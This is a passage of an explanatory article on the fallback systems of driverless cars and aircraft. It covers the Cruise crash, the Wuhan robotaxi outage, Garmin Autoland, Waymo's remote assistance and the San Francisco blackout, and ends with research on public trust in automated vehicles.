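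The US Air Force uses the same principle to keep F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. A computer continually calculates whether an automatic pull-up would still clear the terrain and takes control only just before it would be too late. Pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that acted earlier would keep interrupting them.

Simplex makes reliability easier to prove because engineers can concentrate on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. But the monitor guards only against dangers that someone has written into it. It also needs accurate information about the state of the system. A fighter jet can compare its position with a terrain map, but a robotaxi has to recognise people, vehicles and debris. That takes the same kind of elaborate perception software that Simplex was supposed to save engineers from having to trust.

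### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again with the woman trapped underneath.

Cruise (2024) released an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm, of why a car that had hit a pedestrian tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. The software ordered an emergency stop after some collisions and a pull-over into the outermost lane after others, including side impacts. It had an inaccurate record of the pedestrian's position, so it classified a frontal collision as a side impact and ordered the pull-over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map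 mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras the whole time, but the software never classified them as part of a person. Her body was holding back one of the wheels, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a different fallback, a degraded mode that brought the car to a halt. Koopman says it might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

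Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their approval before moving. Designers were certainly under pressure because stranded robotaxis had drawn so much criticism, and he infers from the events that they may have been in a hurry to clear the road.

Koopman also thinks that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and that seems right. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, but that an alert one would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without investigating. The software did drive on, even though it could react faster than a person.

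Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said its update would have kept the car stationary in this crash. Staying put is probably the best rule after a car hits something unidentified, but it can be a poor one in moving traffic.

### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Apollo Go had over 1,000 vehicles in the city.

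Some of the cars were stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads. The doors opened, but passengers were reluctant to step out into fast traffic, and some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos seemed to show other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

The only official explanation is a suspected "system failure". Police said on 1 April that the investigation was continuing, and the next day an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings. Five months later, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause, though it had resumed service in parts of the city.

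Unofficial accounts mostly blame a communications failure. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that a recorded message in one car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the company's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, says the lost link triggered a "minimal risk" stop in every car, but names no source for this.

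A fault in the link is a plausible cause, because so many cars are unlikely to develop separate faults on the same evening, but nobody has published evidence to confirm it. If the link did fail, the cars may have been following their instructions when they stopped. Zhu thought they should have pulled over instead. At least one car seems to have been able to, since a passenger told Wang that his car left the main carriageway after the in-car emergency system responded. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to use their own equipment to handle a lost connection.

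### When a fault reaches the backup too

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said the outage showed that driverless technology could "still go wrong in completely new ways". The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), which quotes him, contrasts the outage with a human driver falling ill at the wheel, which creates a single hazard. Other drivers can usually avoid one stationary car, but a hundred can block the roads that police and recovery crews need to reach them. A minimal risk condition designed for a single car may therefore be a bad one for a fleet.

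The Wuhan outage may also have been a common-cause failure of the cars and their backup. If the cars did lose their connection, the same fault stopped them and made it harder for remote staff to get them moving. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and so many Waymo cars sent requests for help at once that some came to a standstill.

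Even a small overlap between the two failures does a lot of damage. Suppose a main system fails once in 100,000 hours, and its backup fails to work on one occasion in 1,000 (both figures are invented). If the failures are independent, both happen together once in 100 million hours. But suppose that one in every 100 failures of the main system also disables the backup:

1/100,000 × (1/100 + 99/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1.1 per 10 million hours

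With the shared fault, the combination fails about once in 9 million hours, 11 times as often as without it. Making the backup ten times as reliable would barely help, because the shared fault causes almost all the remaining risk. The designer would do better to remove what the backup and the main system have in common.

Airbus's mechanical backup follows this reasoning, since it works without electricity. Similarly, a car that must cope with a lost connection can carry a map and stopping rules on board. But a backup can rarely be completely independent. Both controllers in a Simplex car, for example, rely on data about where the road is, and fog or a wrong map can give both of them wrong information.

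### An emergency landing with the pilots awake

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is a fallback for small aircraft whose pilots can no longer fly. Once active, it chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilots stop responding or the cabin loses pressure. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that Garmin confirmed the system's first activation in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025.

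A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. The aircraft's emergency systems engaged anyway, and the pilots decided to leave them on. Autoland flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely, while broadcasting over the radio that there was a "pilot incapacitation".

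The operator's reasons, given in a statement printed in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, were that the aircraft was in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on it, and nobody knew why the pressure had gone. The statement also mentions the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". For example, the pilots could not keep its navigation and take back the radio. According to The Air Current, one of them was heard saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. The controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio and closed the airport to other traffic.

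The false announcement did no apparent harm. Assuming the worst makes sense when a cabin loses pressure, because a pilot may pass out within seconds. But Garmin had designed the whole system around that assumption. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its pilots is unlikely to end well, and that this justified certifying Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system. Meeting the airliner standard would have made Autoland too expensive for most small aircraft.

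Straub's argument depends on whether the pilots can still fly. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100. If the pilots are unconscious and would otherwise certainly crash, it saves 99 flights in 100. If they are fit and would land safely 999 times in 1,000 on their own, handing over to Autoland makes a crash ten times as likely. The Colorado pilots were somewhere in between, since the conditions were bad and they might still have lost consciousness. Their choice is easy to defend, but regulators had not approved the system for that use, and the approved manual limits it to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation.

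Any fallback for a rare emergency is likely to activate by mistake much more often than in a real emergency. If the cars in a fleet need to stop once in a million hours, and a monitor stops them by mistake once in 10,000 hours, there will be 100 needless stops for every necessary one. If one needless stop in 1,000 causes a serious crash, needless stops will cause one crash for every ten real emergencies, which is acceptable if the fallback usually works. If one in 50 does, they will cause two crashes for every real emergency, more than the fallback could prevent. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will miss some real emergencies.

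### Backups that hardly ever run

Garmin's Autoland was certified in 2020 and made its first emergency landing more than five years later. An observer who knew only that it had succeeded in its one attempt would put its chance of succeeding next time at two in three, according to the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods. Confidence in Autoland therefore rests almost entirely on Garmin's extensive flight tests and failure analysis rather than on that landing.

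A backup that is seldom used can also break without anyone noticing. If such faults occur at a constant rate λ and an inspection every T years finds and repairs them, the backup is out of order for a fraction of the time equal to roughly:

λT/2

A backup that breaks once in ten years and is inspected annually is unavailable about 5% of the time. Monthly inspections reduce this to about 0.4%. For simple equipment, frequent testing is therefore a cheap remedy, and it may be worth more than a better component.

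Inspections are less useful for finding out whether a fallback suits the emergency. Autoland's designers thought mostly about frightened passengers, so they built a screen to keep passengers away from the flight controls. They spent less time on what a conscious pilot might want. A pilot supervising the system would need to know that it cannot abandon a landing and try again, but the manual leaves this out. The Air Current could not find out whether any operator trained its pilots to work with Autoland. Garmin says it will use what it learns from each activation to improve the system.

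Drills and simulations could teach some of those lessons sooner, but someone has to think of the situation first. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise staff discussed whether anyone could have expected their software to keep track of a pedestrian thrown from one car into the path of another. Koopman reports that their words included "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical".

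## What do remote staff do for driverless cars, and when does their help fail?

When a driverless car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it can request help from a person in a remote centre. Companies disagree about what this job is like. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents usually deal with a car for only a few seconds.

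### From the question to the answer

When a driverless car's software encounters something ambiguous, it can send a question to remote staff. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed without an answer. An assignment system then sends the question to a free agent certified to handle that type. The agent might check whether the cabin is clean or provide a path around an obstacle.

The agent reviews the situation and replies. This takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including data transmission time, according to Waymo's February 2026 letter to a US senator. The software keeps control of the car in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers. The software does not have to act on the advice immediately. In Waymo's example, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent then returns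 to a pool and waits for a question from another car.

A senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. Remote staff can be most useful after a crash, when nobody in the car can take charge. When a Waymo hit and slightly injured a school pupil in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

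Waymo had about 70 agents on duty in February 2026, roughly half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Its fleet had 3,000 vehicles then and has grown since. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that a later recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Seventy agents would be one for every 55 of those vehicles, though Waymo may have hired more.

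### Advising a car and driving it

Waymo's median one-way delay between a car and a remote agent is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal if the agent were steering. But the agent gives advice, and the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to look and answer.

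Tesla's remote staff can drive the car. Tesla describes this as a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool, which can prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

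Low speed has not prevented crashes by remote operators. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi with a safety monitor on board. In one, in July 2025, the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In a third crash, in Houston in May 2026, an operator drove a car into a tree stump while trying to get it out of a dead-end road, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether three crashes is many or few, because the company does not disclose how often its staff take over.

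The table below combines the companies' own descriptions with delays that Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad (median) |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
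| May Mobility | No | 100–140, and 500 at worst |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Motional | No | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | No | 333 at worst |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. He asked how often their vehicles request help and how often a person's input changes what the vehicle does. Every company refused to say how often its staff intervene.

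May Mobility replied that the figures change quickly and that no standard makes them comparable between companies. Waymo called them trade secrets. It also said that requests per mile had fallen, and argued that the number of requests reveals little about its software because most requests resolve themselves. That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions change the driving plan, which would exclude requests that resolve themselves. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of a good safety record is due to the software and how much to the remote staff.

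Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% in 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Software can therefore take over work from remote staff, though these percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell. Motional also said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss.

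Markey criticised Waymo for using agents abroad, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and keeps the most complex work in the United States. Markey's concern about licences is reasonable, since an agent may have to interpret an American road sign or signal. His concern about delay is more convincing for remote driving than for advice. In his report, he cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

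### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they can usually cross without help. But sometimes the software sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

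The cars coped for several hours, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that some lights had failed by noon but that requests for remote help did not rise far above normal until about 5 p.m. Agents then took longer to reply, and some cars waited at intersections on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

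Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Not all the stops were at dark traffic signals, and some cars may have stopped because of traffic.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though that figure seems to count stops rather than cars. It also reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed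 its answers to the hotline. The cars and the emergency services therefore had trouble reaching Waymo's staff at the same time.

Early accounts did not rule out other explanations. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also disabled cellular networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith considered three possible causes: a lost connection, cars that rejected the advice they received, and a poor system for handling more requests than the staff could answer. Waymo's later account supports the last explanation. Koopman, quoted by Fortune, called the incident an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

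Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. Aurora says its trucks will do something similar if an agent does not respond for any reason. In San Francisco, the cars seem to have kept their connection and waited for a reply, so a fallback for lost connections would not have helped. Smith argues that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it may belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to finish the task.

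### How seventy agents run out

A simple queue model shows how a pool of remote agents that is large enough on most days can fail quickly. The 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles are Waymo's figures. The other inputs are assumed, although 800 is close to the number of cars that drove in the blackout area.

If an agent takes 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, suppose each car asks one question an hour:

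3,000 / 60 = 50 requests per minute

Twenty-five agents could handle that, so 70 seem more than enough. If the cars request help independently of one another, the number of requests in a minute will typically be within about seven (the square root of 50) above or below 50, and chance alone would almost never produce 140.

Now suppose that a blackout makes 800 cars ask every two minutes, while the other 2,200 continue as before:

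800/2 + 2,200/60 ≈ 437 requests per minute

437 − 140 ≈ 297 added to the backlog each minute

The backlog cannot keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting does not ask again. If w is the time in minutes from a question to its answer, the queue settles when requests arrive as fast as agents clear them:

800/(2 + w) + 2,200/(60 + w) = 140, so w ≈ 5.5 minutes

At any moment, about 590 of the 800 cars in the blackout would be waiting for help. If the agents answered requests in order, about 185 cars outside the blackout would also be waiting. A shared pool of agents can shift help from quiet cities to busy ones, but it can also spread one city's delay to the others.

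If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request, 70 agents working at this speed could have answered them all in 50 minutes, and the real number of requests was almost certainly smaller. The backlog suggests that fewer agents were available for this kind of question, that answers took longer, or that many of the requests came close together. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a car at the back would not have helped until the one in front moved.

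Pooling agents works as long as the cars need help at different times. A blackout makes hundreds of cars need help at once, and a suspected network fault may have similarly stopped the Apollo Go fleet in Wuhan. Handling the surge in this example would take about 219 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests that cars send to remote staff. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars need less confirmation there, and an alert warns the company when requests about unlit traffic lights suddenly increase. Zoox says that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Zoox's approach is more general because nobody has to predict the cause of a surge. After an earthquake, for example, cars might request help with cracked roads and fallen wires, which a blackout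 setting does not cover.

### The school bus in Austin

A remote agent can also answer quickly and be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an automated vehicle passed the bus anyway.

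An empty Waymo coming toward a school bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another vehicle passed while it waited for an answer. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but there was no crash.

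The Waymo was more cautious than most of the traffic around it until it received help from the remote agent. The car would have stayed within the law for longer if its software had kept waiting or the agent had never replied, so in this case the human supervisor removed a safeguard that was already in place.

In his report, Markey asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The licence question is less pressing because the agent was not in the Philippines, where Waymo uses staff with foreign licences. The NTSB has not determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage them to rush, but nothing published so far shows that it did in this case.

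Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after earlier incidents with school buses. The problem continued after the January case, and investigators added an incident from 25 March to their inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

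### Who checks the agent's answer?

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. In his report, Markey argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The companies' claim is more plausible when the car can check the advice against its own sensors. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, for example, the sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the software needs an agent to determine whether a bus has active signals, it may have no independent way to detect a wrong answer.

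It can still compare the answer with what it already believed. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus is loading pupils, and agents answer such questions wrongly one time in 50 (both figures are invented). After the agent says "No", the probability that the bus is loading is still:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That probability is far too high to drive past children because of one reply. If a second agent also said "No", it would fall to about 0.4%, but only if the two agents made mistakes independently, and a blurred picture could mislead both. The NTSB has not published how confident Waymo's software was or how it weighed the reply.

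A company could limit second opinions to answers that let a car do something it otherwise wouldn't. Waiting a few more seconds behind a school bus does little harm. But in a blackout almost every request is for permission to go, so this rule could double the agents' work just when they were falling behind. A better design would ask for a second opinion only when an error could seriously hurt someone, and would give the car a safe place to wait if neither agent answered.

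### New rules for remote staff

On 28 April 2026, California adopted regulations that set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The 30-second limit directly addresses the hotline failure, but the announcement mentions no similar limit on how long a car may wait for an agent.

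There are no federal standards for remote assistance yet. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and said he was working on a bill. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reported in May on a separate proposal that would require all remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be in the United States. That requirement would settle the argument about staff abroad but would not have prevented the mistake in Michigan.

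California's rules also require companies to report "immobilizations", including whether several of their cars stopped at once. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a stop in a traffic lane counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane until a remote agent gives it guidance, and then drives on, does not count. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on by itself, so companies would not have to include them in the new reports.

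## Why does one visible failure outweigh many unseen successes?

A crash happens at a particular place and time, and somebody may film it, but a crash that a machine avoids leaves nothing to film. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Nobody can identify the people who escaped injury, and they don't know it themselves, but anyone can learn about the pedestrian whom a Cruise robotaxi dragged along a San Francisco street.

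Human supervisors have the same problem, since passengers may never hear about the malfunctions that pilots deal with.

News coverage is also misleading because it mostly reports crashes and seldom the miles driven. Suppose a fleet has one serious crash per 100 million miles. If it drives 1 million miles a month, it will have one crash about every eight years. If it grows to 100 million miles a month, it will have about one every month. The cars are as safe as before, but someone following the news would think they were getting worse. Rafe and Das (2026) point out in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* that roughly 100 people die on American roads every day. Few of those deaths make national news. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, so this coverage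 probably affects their estimates of the risk.

### Dread and warning signs

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risks of dozens of activities and technologies. Laypeople's ratings depended heavily on *dread*, not just on the number of deaths. Dread was greatest for hazards that people could not control and that might kill many at once. The ratings also depended, though less, on how new or poorly understood a hazard seemed.

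Slovic also argued that an accident can be a signal of what may happen next. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause a great deal because it may be a warning of something worse. The standard example is the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, which killed nobody at the time but did enormous damage to the American nuclear industry.

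Driverless cars are new, and their passengers have no control over them. One car can't kill as many people as a reactor might, so on that count it should cause less dread. An outage across a whole fleet, like the one in Wuhan, is closer to the hazards Slovic described.

### Losing confidence in a machine that errs

Some of the reaction seems to be specific to machines. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. Some first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for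 the model's predictions or their own on the next ten students, at a dollar for each close prediction.

The model was more accurate in all five experiments. When ranking American states by number of air passengers, people made errors almost twice as large as the model's. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it. Those who saw both the model's and a human's predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while watching a human make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

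People who had never seen the model perform were generally more confident in it than in the human. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They note that other researchers often cite the 2015 experiments as evidence about the use of algorithms in general, although the experiments concern what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake.

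One possible reason is that people expect a person to learn from a mistake and a machine to repeat it. This is partly wrong for driverless cars, since an engineer can fix the software in every car.

The experiments involved a few dollars and a model that was slightly wrong almost every time, so they differ from a rare fatal crash. They were more favorable to the machine than real life in one way, because participants saw its good predictions as well as its bad ones, while most people hear about a driverless car only when something goes wrong.

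### Do people blame the machine more?

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University compared reactions to the same incident with a machine or a person driving. They gave 206 people in the UK six illustrated stories, such as one in which a child runs out between parked cars. Each story had three versions, ending in a near-miss, a collision without injury or a collision with injuries. Half the participants read that the car was driven by an autonomous system with "an impeccable safety record", and half that it was driven by an experienced driver with an equally good record.

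In five of the six stories, people blamed the machine more. The exception was a story about pedestrians near a stopped bus, where people blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a good driver who sees a stopped bus to anticipate passengers crossing the road. They tested this on another 200 people by varying how much warning the driver had. In one story, a pedestrian at the kerb faced either towards the road or away from it before stepping out. People tended to blame the human more when there was a clear warning, and the machine more when there was not.

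The effect was small, but it is evidence against a general prejudice. People seem to expect quick reactions from a machine and foresight from a person, and to blame each for failing at what it should be good at. Those expectations may not match what current driving software can do.

In later experiments, reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues studied how people judge automated cars that use discretion, such as by crossing the centre line to get round an obstacle or avoid someone. When crossing was legal, people blamed the machine more than a human driver in emergencies, but there was no clear difference in calmer situations, such as overtaking a cyclist. When crossing was illegal, they blamed the machine more in both. In a third experiment, people still blamed the machine more even though it obeyed the law and stayed in its lane.

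Trust differed more than blame did. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their trust in the human driver at 7.3 and in the machine at 5.2 after the legal manoeuvres, and at 6.2 and 3.9 after the illegal ones. But one group's general trust in driverless cars did not fall significantly after they read nine stories in which a driverless car made a legal manoeuvre and then had a collision. People who read about nine collisions that followed illegal manoeuvres became less willing to use driverless cars. The reason for a crash may therefore matter as much as the crash, at least to people who have read a full account of it.

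### How much safer does the machine have to be?

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent indirectly estimated how much safer than human drivers people require driverless cars to be. They gave people in South Korea and China a list of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked how acceptable each was. Some people answered about a future with driverless cars and others about human drivers. The share who accepted a risk fell steadily as the risk grew, so the researchers could calculate the level of risk that a given share would accept for each kind of vehicle. Dividing the human figure by the driverless one shows how many times as safe the driverless car has to be for the same share of people to accept it.

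| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The Chinese answers came from a survey of 499 people that Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) had first reported in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*

These ratios are easier to believe than the risk levels behind them. Half of the Korean respondents accepted about 10 deaths a year per million people with human drivers, and about 2 per million with driverless cars. The real Korean rate was about 85 per million. By their own answers, most respondents should have found ordinary driving unacceptable, yet Koreans still travel by car, so people evidently tolerate more risk than they say they will.

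To find out why people hold driverless cars to a higher standard, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a driverless car, and told them the ride was as safe as one with an average human driver. The students accepted less risk from the driverless car, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. Perhaps they did not believe the two were equally safe, which would be reasonable, since people know far more about taxi drivers than about a new machine.

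Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would, or about one-sixth as many, which is better than either country's standard for injuries. Americans may have a stricter standard than Koreans or Chinese do, but the result suggests that a better injury record would not win people over unless they also knew about it and believed it.

People may also reject the comparison with an average driver. Rafe and Das cite research in which most people rated themselves as better than average, so a promise that a self-driving car is "safer than the average human driver" does not impress them. Many of them could be right, because drunk and reckless drivers push up the average crash rate. A careful driver with half the average crash rate would take on more risk by switching to a car with two-thirds of the average rate.

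### Fifteen points of trust, more or less

*A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that drivers' fear of self-driving cars was easing in January 2018, based on long-running surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA). *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* (Hawkins) reported that the share of drivers too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% to 73% after several well-publicised crashes, including one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

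That looks like the effect of visible failures, but later changes fit that explanation less well. Fear rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade publication. The Cruise crash in San Francisco happened in October 2023, months after that poll, and AAA's research director had not expected the rise.

AAA also asks drivers whether they would trust a self-driving car. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, 15% said they would in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. In 2025, 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. The 2025 poll had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so the small rise in trust from 2024 may be partly due to chance.

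*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, a later study from AAA's research foundation (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), found that comfort with robotaxis declined over the period and that malfunction was the most common worry. Comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose. Passengers have no control over a train either, so lack of control cannot be the whole explanation. Trains are more familiar, and people may find it easier to imagine how a vehicle on rails would fail.

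### Are people who have ridden in one more comfortable?

Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 7% had ridden in a driverless car. Of those, 72% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else.

People who have ridden in driverless cars chose to ride and may have already been comfortable with the cars, so their comfort doesn't show that a ride wins people over. Younger and more educated Americans are more comfortable with driverless cars, and they are also more likely to have ridden in one. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely as those with some college education.

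A rough calculation shows how far self-selection could go. Imagine that riding changes nobody's mind. The survey's figures then imply that 20% of the people who were already comfortable have taken a ride, and under 3% of the people who were not:

comfortable: (0.07 × 0.72) / 0.247 ≈ 20%

not comfortable: (0.07 × 0.28) / 0.753 ≈ 2.6%

For self-selection alone to explain the whole gap, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely to ride as uncomfortable ones. That is possible, since the ratio is well within the range of the differences by age and education. But self-selection probably doesn't explain all of it, because people also try robotaxis for other reasons. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 riders in China, who mostly gave low cost, curiosity and friends' recommendations as their reasons for a first ride. Even after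 riding, some felt anxious about the lack of control, while others thought the cars safer than human drivers. Measuring the effect of a ride would require surveying the same people before and after it, preferably with people randomly assigned to ride or not.

However, people who had ridden in a driverless car were about as likely as those who had not to want to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. About three in four adults wanted this. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, similarly found that people would use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its results even slightly. A manual control may therefore make people more willing to ride even if they never touch it. It may not make them safer, because a passenger who has been reading a book is poorly prepared to take over in an emergency.

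### Does stated trust predict use?

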